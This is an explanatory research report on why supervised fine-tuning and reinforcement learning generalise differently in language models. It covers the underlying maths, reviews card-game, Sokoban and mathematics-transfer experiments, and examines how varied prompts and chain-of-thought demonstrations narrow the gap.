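# Why supervised fine-tuning memorises demonstrations while reinforcement learning generalises, and whether reweighting can close the gap

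## What do the two kinds of training do, and what counts as memorising?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text in very large collections of documents. Developers then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems, mainly by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to produce demonstrations, which are worked responses written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many models go through both, usually SFT first.

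Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task and reached the conclusion in their title, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. Other researchers have since disputed how far that conclusion holds and what explains it, and several have proposed small changes to SFT that might remove the difference. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how each method changes a model's probabilities.

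### Imitating demonstrations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y | x) for a response y to a prompt x. π stands for policy, the RL term for a rule that chooses actions, which for a language model is this distribution over responses.

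SFT lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the demonstrations. For a demonstration with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

−log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens the model finds least likely affect its training most. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) points out that SFT fits the frequencies of the demonstrations and does not explicitly distinguish correct from incorrect. If seven in ten demonstrations solve a problem by one method, a perfectly trained model will use that method seven times in ten. Correctness affects training only when someone filters the data beforehand. For example, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) kept only demonstrations with correct answers.

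### Learning from rewards

RL starts from rollouts, which are complete responses that the model samples during training. A verifier then scores each one. For mathematics this can be a program that returns 1 if the final answer is equivalent to a reference answer and 0 if it is not, the arrangement in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The scores enter the update through the policy gradient:

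change in weights ∝ average over rollouts of A(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make response y more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better this response scored than the model usually does on the prompt. The update makes the response more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. Lambert (2026) explains in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting the usual score leaves the expected update unchanged but makes individual updates much less noisy.

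Algorithms differ largely in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Chu and colleagues used, trains a second network to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of n responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … rₙ) / (standard deviation of r₁ … rₙ)

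Every token of response i receives the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct response has an advantage of 1 if half of the 64 are correct and 7.9 if it is the only correct one, so rare successes get more weight. If all 64 fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes no reward signal. GRPO also clips the update to limit how far a token's probability moves from its value at sampling time, and the original version penalises drift from a reference model.

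Rollouts are on-policy data because the model being trained produced them, while demonstrations from a person or another model are off-policy. The distinction is somewhat loose. Lambert notes that some researchers also count text from an earlier version of the same model as on-policy, and that RL runs commonly take one to four steps on a batch before sampling again, so any step after the first uses rollouts from a slightly older version of the model.

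In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reduce the difference between RL and SFT to two features: RL trains on text the model itself generates, and it gives some of that text a negative weight. The negative weight lowers the probability of bad responses, which SFT has no mechanism to do.

### A prompt with three correct answers

Most problems have more than one good response, if only because the same solution can take different wordings. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, of which A, B and C are correct and D is wrong. The model starts with probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, and the only demonstration shows A. (Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task with a similar structure, in which any even digit was a correct label for a picture of an even digit.)

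We can treat each answer as a single choice with a score, where its probability is proportional to e raised to that score, as in the output layer of a language model. With a step size of 1, an SFT step adds 1 − p to the score of A and subtracts p from the score of every other answer, where p is the current probability of the answer whose score is changing. The four scores change by +0.90, −0.40, −0.20 and −0.30.

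An RL step adds p × advantage to each score. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) identifies this quantity as the learning signal. The average reward is 0.7 at the start, so the advantage is 0.3 for a correct answer and −0.7 for D. The scores therefore change by +0.03, +0.12, +0.06 and −0.21. This is the average step over many rollouts, with no KL penalty. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would make the step larger without changing its direction.

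| | A (correct, demonstrated) | B (correct) | C (correct) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After one SFT step | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| After one RL step | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| SFT until D falls to 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RL until D falls to 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

A single step of SFT and a single step of RL improve accuracy almost equally, because D's probability falls by about the same amount in each. But SFT also lowers the probabilities of B and C. B, a correct answer, loses twice as much as D because it started with a higher probability. RL raises the probabilities of all three correct answers, though A's rises only slightly.

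The two results diverge with longer training. SFT ends with nearly all the probability on the demonstrated answer. RL ends with most of it on B, and the probability of A halves even though A is correct. RL can therefore make a correct answer less likely. Sinha and colleagues prove that when two answers earn the same above-average reward, the likelier one gains more probability, so the policy increasingly concentrates on one answer.

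RL also depends on the model sampling a correct answer. If A were the only correct answer and had a probability of 0.001, a group of 64 rollouts would include it about 6% of the time, and the other groups would provide no signal. SFT would start raising A's probability immediately.

The arithmetic leaves out generalisation, which is the point in dispute. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step on one prompt also changes its answers to others, including prompts outside the training set. Only experiments can show whether those changes help.

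### KL divergence and its two directions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

It is zero when the two are identical. In the example, with the new policy as P and the starting policy as Q, one SFT step moves the model by 0.12 and one RL step moves it by 0.009, for roughly the same reduction in error.

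KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q because it averages over the first distribution alone. Let P be the demonstrations, which contain only A, and let Q be the starting model, which gives A a probability of 0.10. KL(P‖Q) is then log(1/0.10), or about 2.3. KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because the model gives some probability to answers that never occur in the demonstrations. With P as the target and Q as the model, KL(P‖Q) is called forward KL and penalises the model for missing what the target contains. KL(Q‖P) is called reverse KL, which penalises producing what the target lacks.

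SFT minimises forward KL. Its average loss equals KL(demonstrations‖model) plus the entropy of the demonstrations, a constant that training cannot alter. RL corresponds to reverse KL if its objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Chen and colleagues set out the derivation: maximising that objective is the same as minimising KL(model‖q), where

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

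and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The two methods have different targets as well as different directions. SFT trains the model towards the demonstrator's answers, which are all A in the example. RL with the penalty trains it towards the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers scaled down. With β = 0.1, that target puts a probability of 0.14 on A, 0.57 on B, 0.29 on C and almost zero on D, so the correct answers keep their original proportions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows a consequence of this difference in a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, whereas the RL target still includes it.

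The analysis above assumes the penalty. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the optimum without it is the sequence with the highest reward. When rewards are only 0 or 1, many sequences tie, so in the example any mixture of A, B and C is optimal. Lambert reports that many developers now switch the penalty off when they train models to reason, and Shenfeld and colleagues ran their experiments without it. The formula for q does not strictly describe such runs.

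### Four meanings of generalisation

Test cases that resemble the training data are in-distribution, and those that differ from it are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD cases can differ in several ways, and researchers use "generalisation" to describe at least four distinct results.

One kind of generalisation is following a changed rule. In the card game of Chu and colleagues, the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, the prompt gives their values as 11, 12 and 13. In the study's navigation task, the test replaces compass directions with left and right. The study also varies appearance, such as the colour of the cards.

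In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) separately test whether models can solve harder cases than those they were trained on. They train models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with one box on a six-by-six grid. The hardest test has two boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. The instructions are unchanged, but the model has to plan further ahead.

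A model may also carry gains from one subject to another. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, train on mathematics and measure this transfer with an index:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

A model that improves by 50% on mathematics and by 10% on the other tasks has an index of 20, and a negative index means that the other tasks got worse. The index can mislead because a small gain in mathematics inflates it. One of the paper's SFT models, whose average mathematics score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, had an index of 741.5 on other reasoning tasks. The RL model's mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 53.8, and its index was 79.6.

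Finally, a model can keep or forget its old abilities. Chen and colleagues measure forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside the training target. In practice, forgetting overlaps with transfer. Huan and colleagues use IFEval, a test of instruction following, as a transfer task, while Shenfeld and colleagues use it to check prior abilities. A fall in the IFEval score would count as negative transfer in the first study and as forgetting in the second.

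### What counts as memorising

The word "memorise" is similarly ambiguous. In a footnote, Chu and colleagues define memorisation as a model's capacity to generate near-exact copies of training examples, but their evidence for it is that models fail when the rules or appearances change. A model can fail in this way without copying anything. For example, a model that has learned to solve any hand in which the jack counts as 10, including hands absent from its training data, will fail once the jack counts as 11 because the rule it learned is too narrow. A low score on the changed game is therefore poor evidence of copying, though it is good evidence that what the model learned depends on the old rule. From here on, this report uses "memorising" in a broader sense, to mean doing well on cases like those in training by reproducing trained patterns that fail when the task changes.

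## What did the experiments that found the gap measure?

The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises rests largely on two tasks in which Chu and colleagues could change a rule or a picture after training. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open-weight Meta model that takes text and images as input. They first trained it on each task with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with either more SFT or RL (PPO), and compared the results at equal computation. RL also has to generate its rollouts, so by their formula each token of RL training in the card game took as much computation as three tokens of SFT, and SFT therefore trained on about three times as many tokens.

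### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must make 24 with an equation that uses every card once. For example, a hand might contain an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. In training, the king counts as 10, so 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 is a solution. In the rule test, the king counts as 13, so the model has to find a different equation, such as 3 × (13 − 6 + 1). Every hand in the rule test contains at least one face card.

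A program checks the equation. During RL, it gives a reward of 5 for a correct equation and between −1 and −3 for a wrong one, depending on the type of error. After a wrong answer, it adds a message to the prompt saying the attempt failed, and the model tries again. The model has up to five attempts per hand and wins if any of them succeeds.

The navigation task, V-IRL, uses street views of real cities. The model follows a written route, and at each point it moves forward, turns or stops. The rule test replaces compass directions with left, right, slightly left and slightly right. A correct action scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the model gets two attempts at each point.

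Both tasks have a text version, which describes the cards or landmarks in words, and a vision version, which shows them in images. In the vision versions, Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw between training and testing. They trained on black suits and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in nine cities around the world.

| Change | Task | After first SFT | After RL | After more SFT |
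|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Rule | Card game, vision | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Rule | Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Rule | Navigation, vision | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Appearance | Card game, vision | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Appearance | Navigation, vision | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The card-game figures are the share of hands won. For navigation, the rule tests count individual steps and the appearance test counts completed routes.

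### What the rule tests show

RL raised the starting checkpoint's score in all four rule tests, and further SFT lowered it. The drop under SFT accounts for between 65% and 88% of the final gap between the two methods. In text navigation, for example, RL gained 11.0 points while SFT lost 79.5. The rule tests are therefore stronger evidence that long SFT on a single rule does harm than that RL produces broad improvement.

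The text navigation task requires little spatial reasoning. A typical instruction tells the model to turn right to face north. It contains both the answer under the old rule (north) and the answer under the new one (right), so the model only has to read the list of permitted actions and choose the word that matches. Chu and colleagues show one failure in which the list offers left, right, slight left and slight right, and the model answers "northwest". The collapse to 1.3% means that the model had stopped following the list, though it may still have known the way.

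In the vision version, which is harder, RL raised accuracy on individual steps to 45.0%. But a route requires many correct steps in a row, and neither RL nor supervised fine-tuning produced a model that completed more than 1% of routes.

The card game does require something new, because the higher card values need different equations. The gain from RL here is small, and the model still lost 85% of hands in the text version after RL, even with five attempts at each. The prompts may also have confused the models. In the examples that Chu and colleagues print for the changed rule, the task description gives the face cards values of 11, 12 and 13, but the answer-format line still counts them as 10. If the tests used this wording, a model that kept to the old rule was following part of its instructions.

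### What the appearance tests show

When the appearance changed, most of the gap came from gains under RL. The navigation test set has only 18 routes, so the percentages correspond to 3 completed routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after more SFT. The RL gain is too large to be an accident of the small sample, whereas the SFT loss is only one route. The RL result also beat the previous best of 44%, which came from a system that relied on a closed OpenAI model.

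Chu and colleagues also measured how often the model read the cards correctly. Its accuracy rose with RL and fell with SFT, and they describe the improvement as a by-product of RL's better generalisation. However, their reward function subtracts 1.5 when the model misreads the cards or, in the navigation task, fails to detect a landmark. RL therefore trained recognition directly, as well as through the reward for the final result.

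SFT also failed to learn the vision version of the card game well. The researchers tried ten more runs with different learning rates and different parts of the model frozen, but none exceeded about 30% on cards like those in training. They suggest that SFT mainly fitted the many tokens of the equation rather than the few that name the cards. Its poor results on red cards are partly due to how poorly it learned the game with the black cards used in training.

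### Repeated attempts and the need for SFT first

The number of attempts made a large difference to how well RL generalised. With computation held equal, Chu and colleagues trained models on the text card game with different limits and measured the gain under the changed rule:

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from RL (percentage points) | 0.48 | 2.15 | 2.99 | 5.99 |

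When the model was allowed only one attempt, RL hardly generalised. RL may have taught the model, among other things, to recover from error messages, which is useful under any rule. The SFT demonstrations gave no practice at this because each contained only a prompt and a correct answer.

Chu and colleagues tested this explanation by running SFT on sequences that included mistakes and the verifier's messages. Performance under the changed rule still fell, so they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than its data. This test weakens the objection about feedback, but it covered only the text card game and did not vary the rule during training.

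RL also depended on SFT. When the researchers applied RL directly to the original Llama model, every run on the text card game failed. The model wrote long, unstructured replies, in one case a Python program to search for the answer, so the verifier could not extract an equation to reward. Too much SFT was also harmful. When RL started from a navigation checkpoint that got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule, it could not restore the lost ability.

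This dependence varies with the model and the task. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested whether models can combine familiar words and structures in new ways. They found RL from scratch unstable, so they began with SFT. GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward then beat SFT on every test, by 0.3 to 6.6 points. By contrast, RL alone did best in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on one task about their own behaviour and tested them on others. SFT followed by RL came second, and SFT alone came last.

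### One rule and no worked reasoning

The original design could also have favoured RL because every training prompt stated the same rule. A model could ignore the sentence about face cards without doing worse in training, but ignoring it would lower its test score. RL used the same fixed rule, though, so the prompt alone cannot explain why the two methods' results differed. SFT may exploit the shortcut sooner, or it may have had more opportunity to do so because it used three times as many training tokens. Lin and colleagues later varied the rule during SFT to find out.

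The card-game demonstrations also contained no reasoning. They listed the cards, their values and a finished equation, but not the search for that equation. Someone who sees only solved hands can more easily learn which equation goes with which hand than how to find one.

The game is small enough that a model could memorise the answers. Lin and colleagues say the original dataset contains 800,000 demonstrations. There are only 1,820 combinations of four cards, ignoring suit and order, and some cannot make 24, so each solvable combination appears hundreds of times on average. High accuracy on familiar hands therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to search for solutions.

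### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan and colleagues, who studied transfer from mathematics to other subjects, first applied their transferability index to more than 20 existing open-weight models. On tasks that require little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage, all nine SFT models in their detailed comparison have negative scores, and five of the six RL models have positive ones. On other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and coding, eight of the nine SFT models also have positive scores.

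The existing models differ in their starting points as well as their training methods. All six RL models started from base models, which had only been pretrained. Seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so they had more instruction-following ability to lose. The advantage of RL disappears in one of the closest comparisons by size. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with RL, scores 15.8 on other reasoning and −6.8 on non-reasoning tasks, while LIMO-32B, trained with SFT, scores 16.8 and −6.7.

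To control for such differences, Huan and colleagues trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL version used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They made one set with the larger model's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, and another without it. The table gives average scores on four tests per group.

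| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, thinking | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no thinking | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The averages for other reasoning come from the individual scores. The paper prints 60.0 for RL, which does not match its four results.)

SFT on long reasoning nearly matched RL in mathematics, so learning less doesn't fully explain why SFT transferred differently. Almost all of SFT's gain on other reasoning tests comes from ACPBench, a test of planning. The base model scored 10.7% there, which is very low for multiple-choice questions and suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected format. Without ACPBench, the average on the other reasoning tests rises from 36.6 to 37.5 with SFT and to 46.2 with RL.

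Answer format probably affects the non-reasoning scores too. On HaluEval, where the model judges whether a text contains made-up information, SFT with thinking reduced accuracy from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so most of the SFT model's replies cannot have been usable answers. When the researchers asked it to write a resignation email, they found that SFT had made words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" more prominent. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* likewise attributes its SFT failures to models no longer being able to produce the varied formats its tests require. Such a model would still be worse for users, but it may have kept more knowledge than the scores imply.

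In the controlled study, SFT made only one and a half passes through the data, at a learning rate 50 times that of RL. It had one demonstration per problem, whereas RL sampled 16 responses. In a similar experiment in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SFT transferred as well as RL once it had as many responses to learn from. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues more broadly that earlier comparisons mix the effects of optimisation, data quality and the starting model's ability. Huan and colleagues themselves favour an explanation based on how far training moves the model, since RL produced a much smaller KL divergence from the base model.

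### Closer matches from 2026

More recent comparisons hold more of the training constant. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) studied abductive reasoning, inferring the explanation that best fits the evidence. Its main method adds rewards for reasoning quality, but the paper also compared SFT with GRPO using a reward for correctness alone. Both methods used the same 1,920 training examples, prompts and response format. SFT made five passes through the data, and the researchers chose its best checkpoint on separate validation examples.

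The models were then tested on 11 unseen tasks, including medical questions, debugging and murder mysteries. For Qwen3-4B, the average score rose by 5.91 points with GRPO and fell by 0.41 with SFT. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it rose by 3.77 with GRPO and fell by 0.42 with SFT. Both results point in the same direction as the earlier studies, but much of the DeepSeek model's gain came from the murder mysteries, where GRPO raised its score from 26.4% to 56.4%. Its average gain with GRPO across the other ten tasks was 1.1 points.

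RL did not transfer well from every kind of data. When Salimi and colleagues ran correctness-only GRPO on a similar number of general reasoning problems, the average fell by 0.80 points for Qwen and 1.73 for DeepSeek. Both models did better after SFT on the abductive examples.

The demonstrations were also unlike anything RL trained on. A Gemini model wrote them after seeing the correct answer, with instructions to justify it, usually in three to five sentences. Such explanations can leave out alternatives that a person would consider before knowing the answer. Training on them may also have taught the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, to reason less.

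Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, removed this difference by training Qwen3-4B-Base on demonstrations it had generated itself. On a synthetic counting task, SFT used the base model's correct samples, while GRPO generated new samples throughout training. In the two comparisons that matched both prompts and the number of samples, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on new problems of the same kind, averaged over three runs each. GRPO led even though only SFT was tuned, with a search over nine settings for each set of prompts.

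Those figures are for in-distribution problems. Chaudhry also tested longer problems with wider ranges of numbers, where GRPO led by 8.3 and 3.5 points. But 26% and 48% of the GRPO models' responses were so long that they hit the length limit and counted as wrong, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion about generalisation from these results.

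## Does the gap survive better demonstrations and longer training?

The early comparisons tested SFT under poor conditions. The card game demonstrations used one fixed rule and included no worked reasoning, while the mathematics training was short and used only one demonstration per problem. Later studies improved these conditions without changing the loss, and SFT then generalised far better, sometimes as well as RL. However, most of the improved demonstrations came from models already trained with RL, so it is less clear that SFT can replace RL.

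### A model that keeps playing by the old rule

Lin and colleagues repeated Chu and colleagues' text card game with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and added Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Their first demonstrations contained only answers: 10,000 solved hands from the original dataset, and the correct next move, found by a search program, for each of 3,981 Sokoban positions. The training prompts called the Sokoban moves up, down, left and right. Some test prompts renamed them, for instance as 1, 2, 3 and 4, without changing the difficulty of the puzzles.

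The replication succeeded. With renamed moves or new card values, accuracy rose briefly early in SFT and then fell to almost zero. The one exception was in the card game, where Qwen still won about a quarter of hands when the face cards were worth 5 or 7.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers measured whether answers were valid as well as whether they were right. A Sokoban answer is valid if it uses one of the move names in the prompt, even if the move is bad. A card-game answer is valid if it gives the face cards their new values and forms a legal equation, whether or not the result is 24. Validity started high and fell quickly during training, which shows that the models could follow the new instructions at first and that SFT made them stop.

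They then built "fake environments", in which the prompt states the new rule but the program scores answers by the old one. A model that had forgotten how to play would fail here too. Llama solved 90% of the Sokoban puzzles and 68% of the card-game hands, close to its 92% and 71% with ordinary prompts, so it could still play well but was following the rule from training. Qwen did the same in Sokoban, solving 93%, but it scored only 1% in the card game, so following the old rule can't explain its errors there.

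Lin and colleagues varied the prompts to stop the models from ignoring the stated rule. Each Sokoban example used four random words as move names and explained what they meant. The card-game examples used several sets of face-card values, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. They also tried two penalties for moving away from the base model, one on the KL divergence from its predictions and the other, called L2, on the squared change in its weights. The table gives Llama's success rates in per cent.

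| Training on answers only | Sokoban, usual moves | Sokoban, numbered moves | Cards, usual values | Cards, all faces 5 | Cards, faces 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 92 | 0 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Varied prompts | 91 | 91 | 82 | 64 | 6 |
| Fixed prompt, L2 penalty 0.05 | 93 | 2 | 34 | 18 | 8 |
| Fixed prompt, L2 penalty 0.5 | 77 | 62 | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Fixed prompt, KL penalty 0.5 | 78 | 44 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

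(Llama is the safer model to use here. Two of the published Qwen rows for the KL penalty in Sokoban are identical to Llama's in every column, probably through a copying error.)

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves, and success in the fake environments fell to zero. Penalties for moving away from the base model helped less. A penalty strong enough to restore much of the instruction following in Sokoban also made the model worse at the original puzzles, and in the card game it stopped the model from learning to play. Staying close to the base model is therefore not enough to produce the kind of generalisation that varied prompts did.

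Varied prompts helped less on the rule that Chu and colleagues tested, shown in the last column, where they raised the score only from 0% to 6%. That test requires the model both to read a new rule and to do arithmetic with numbers above 10, which did not appear in training. Varied prompts solve the problem of reading the rule, but a model trained on bare answers still can't play the changed game. Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported is therefore only partly true.

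### Demonstrations that contain the reasoning

Chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, did fix the failure on the changed game. Lin and colleagues added it to the demonstrations, with and without varied prompts, and compared the results with RL. The hardest Sokoban test has two boxes on a ten-by-ten grid, and the hardest card test deals five cards instead of four. Success rates are again in per cent.

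| Model | Training | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, hardest | Cards, faces 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Answers, varied prompts | 89 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen | CoT, fixed prompt | 80 | 28 | 86 | 26 |
| Qwen | CoT, varied prompts | 98 | 40 | 89 | 29 |
| Qwen | RL | 69 | 10 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama | Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama | CoT, fixed prompt | 43 | 24 | 86 | 18 |
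| Llama | CoT, varied prompts | 95 | 30 | 89 | 23 |
| Llama | RL | 28 | 2 | 76 | 37 |

Under the rule that Chu and colleagues used, CoT raised success from 6% or 7% to 86%, even though every training prompt stated the old rule. A model that works through a hand in writing probably has to state the king's value, which makes the rule harder to ignore. Combining CoT with varied prompts beat RL in every column except five cards, where Llama did better with RL.

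RL had handicaps in this comparison. In Sokoban, it gave full reward only for the move the search program had chosen, so an equally good alternative earned almost nothing. Llama reached just 43% on the training puzzles with RL, so it had not learned the task it was supposed to generalise from. RL also started from a short round of SFT on CoT data, and no RL run used varied prompts. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average score on the tests themselves. The card game gives a fairer comparison than Sokoban, and the margins over RL there are mostly modest.

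Long reasoning also helps outside puzzles. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, keeping only solutions whose final answers a program had confirmed were correct. It compared this dataset with three others of similar size. The first kept only the final write-up of each solution, without the thinking. The second used the same problems with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, which are typically short and sometimes skip steps. The third replaced mathematics with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, again with long reasoning by Qwen3-32B.

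| Training data | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Verified long CoT | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions, thinking removed | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long CoT | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

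GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so the relevant facts were not in the mathematics or game data. Countdown is very close to the card game on which Chu and colleagues saw SFT fail. Llama learned a rule it could not adapt when trained on bare answers to that kind of game, but training on the written-out search, including dead ends and checks, made a model better at science questions and coding. Much of the gain may come from using knowledge the base model already had. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but was weaker at mathematics before training, gained less than one point on MATH500 from the same Countdown data.

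NuminaMath made the model worse in all four columns, including mathematics. Its problems were identical to those in the verified set, so the choice of questions can't be responsible. The researchers attribute the damage to solution quality, and the comparison with the thinking-free write-ups supports this, because neither dataset contains long reasoning. But those write-ups also came from Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family as the model in training, so they were probably closer to what that model would have written. Whatever the cause, a study that uses NuminaMath starts from an unusually weak version of SFT. Wu and colleagues used NuminaMath to test Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the reweighted form of SFT that later sections examine.

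Correct answers don't guarantee good demonstrations either. In a 2026 paper on how reasoning patterns affect SFT, Li, Xi and colleagues compare sets of correct reasoning and find that lower training loss can go with worse generalisation, so the dataset a model fits most easily may not be the best choice. Solutions that keep branching into new approaches can teach a model to explore inefficiently, while those that converge on an answer transfer better.

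### Getting worse before getting better

With long reasoning, results also depend on when in training the model is tested. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* followed Qwen3-14B-Base through eight passes over the verified mathematics data, or 640 updates. The scores below are averages over three runs.

| Passes through the data | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Instructions | Average length of science answers (tokens) |
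|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 1 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 2 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 4 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 8 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

(The paper gives the base model's science score as 44.1% in the comparison of datasets and 41.8% here.)

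After a quarter of a pass through the training data, every score in the table was below the base model's. After one full pass, mathematics had improved by 13 points and science and coding by about four each, but instruction following was still below its starting level. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that SFT improves a model on the subject it was trained on and transfers poorly to others. By the eighth pass, all four scores were above the base model's.

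The answer lengths suggest that at least part of the dip came from the model running out of tokens before it finished, so the knowledge behind its answers may have been intact. The tests cut off responses at 32,768 tokens, and early in training the average science answer ran to 23,300. The model had learned to write "wait" and try another approach before it learned when to stop. In one geometry problem, after half a pass, the model reached an equation it couldn't solve, noticed several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. After eight passes, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, caught the error using a second method, and finished.

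The dip can explain at most part of the poor transfer that Huan and colleagues found. They used the same base model as the longer study, and Qwen3-32B also wrote their demonstrations, so their SFT run may have ended before the recovery. But on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up information, their SFT model scored 2.3%, while the longer study's average over three runs never fell below 50%, even at the bottom of the dip. Differences in how the two groups prompted the models or read their answers probably matter more than the dip on that test.

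The recovery came from repeating examples as much as from training longer. With 640 updates and batches of 32, training for eight passes through 2,560 problems gave 59.9% on science, against 46.8% for a single pass through 20,480. Both runs processed the same number of examples. Eight passes through the full 20,480 gave the best score, 63.3%, but that run used batches of 256 and so processed eight times as much data.

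It was hard to make the model overfit, that is, lose general ability by fitting the training data too closely. After sixteen passes, with a learning rate that fell gradually from 5 × 10⁻⁵ towards zero, the model still scored 63.3% on science and 58.0% on coding. Holding the rate constant lowered the science score by about one point and the coding score by about three. The scores fell sharply, to 49.7% and 30.9%, only when the researchers also doubled the rate, which lowered the competition mathematics score too. Long training is therefore fairly safe at moderate learning rates, at least for this model and data.

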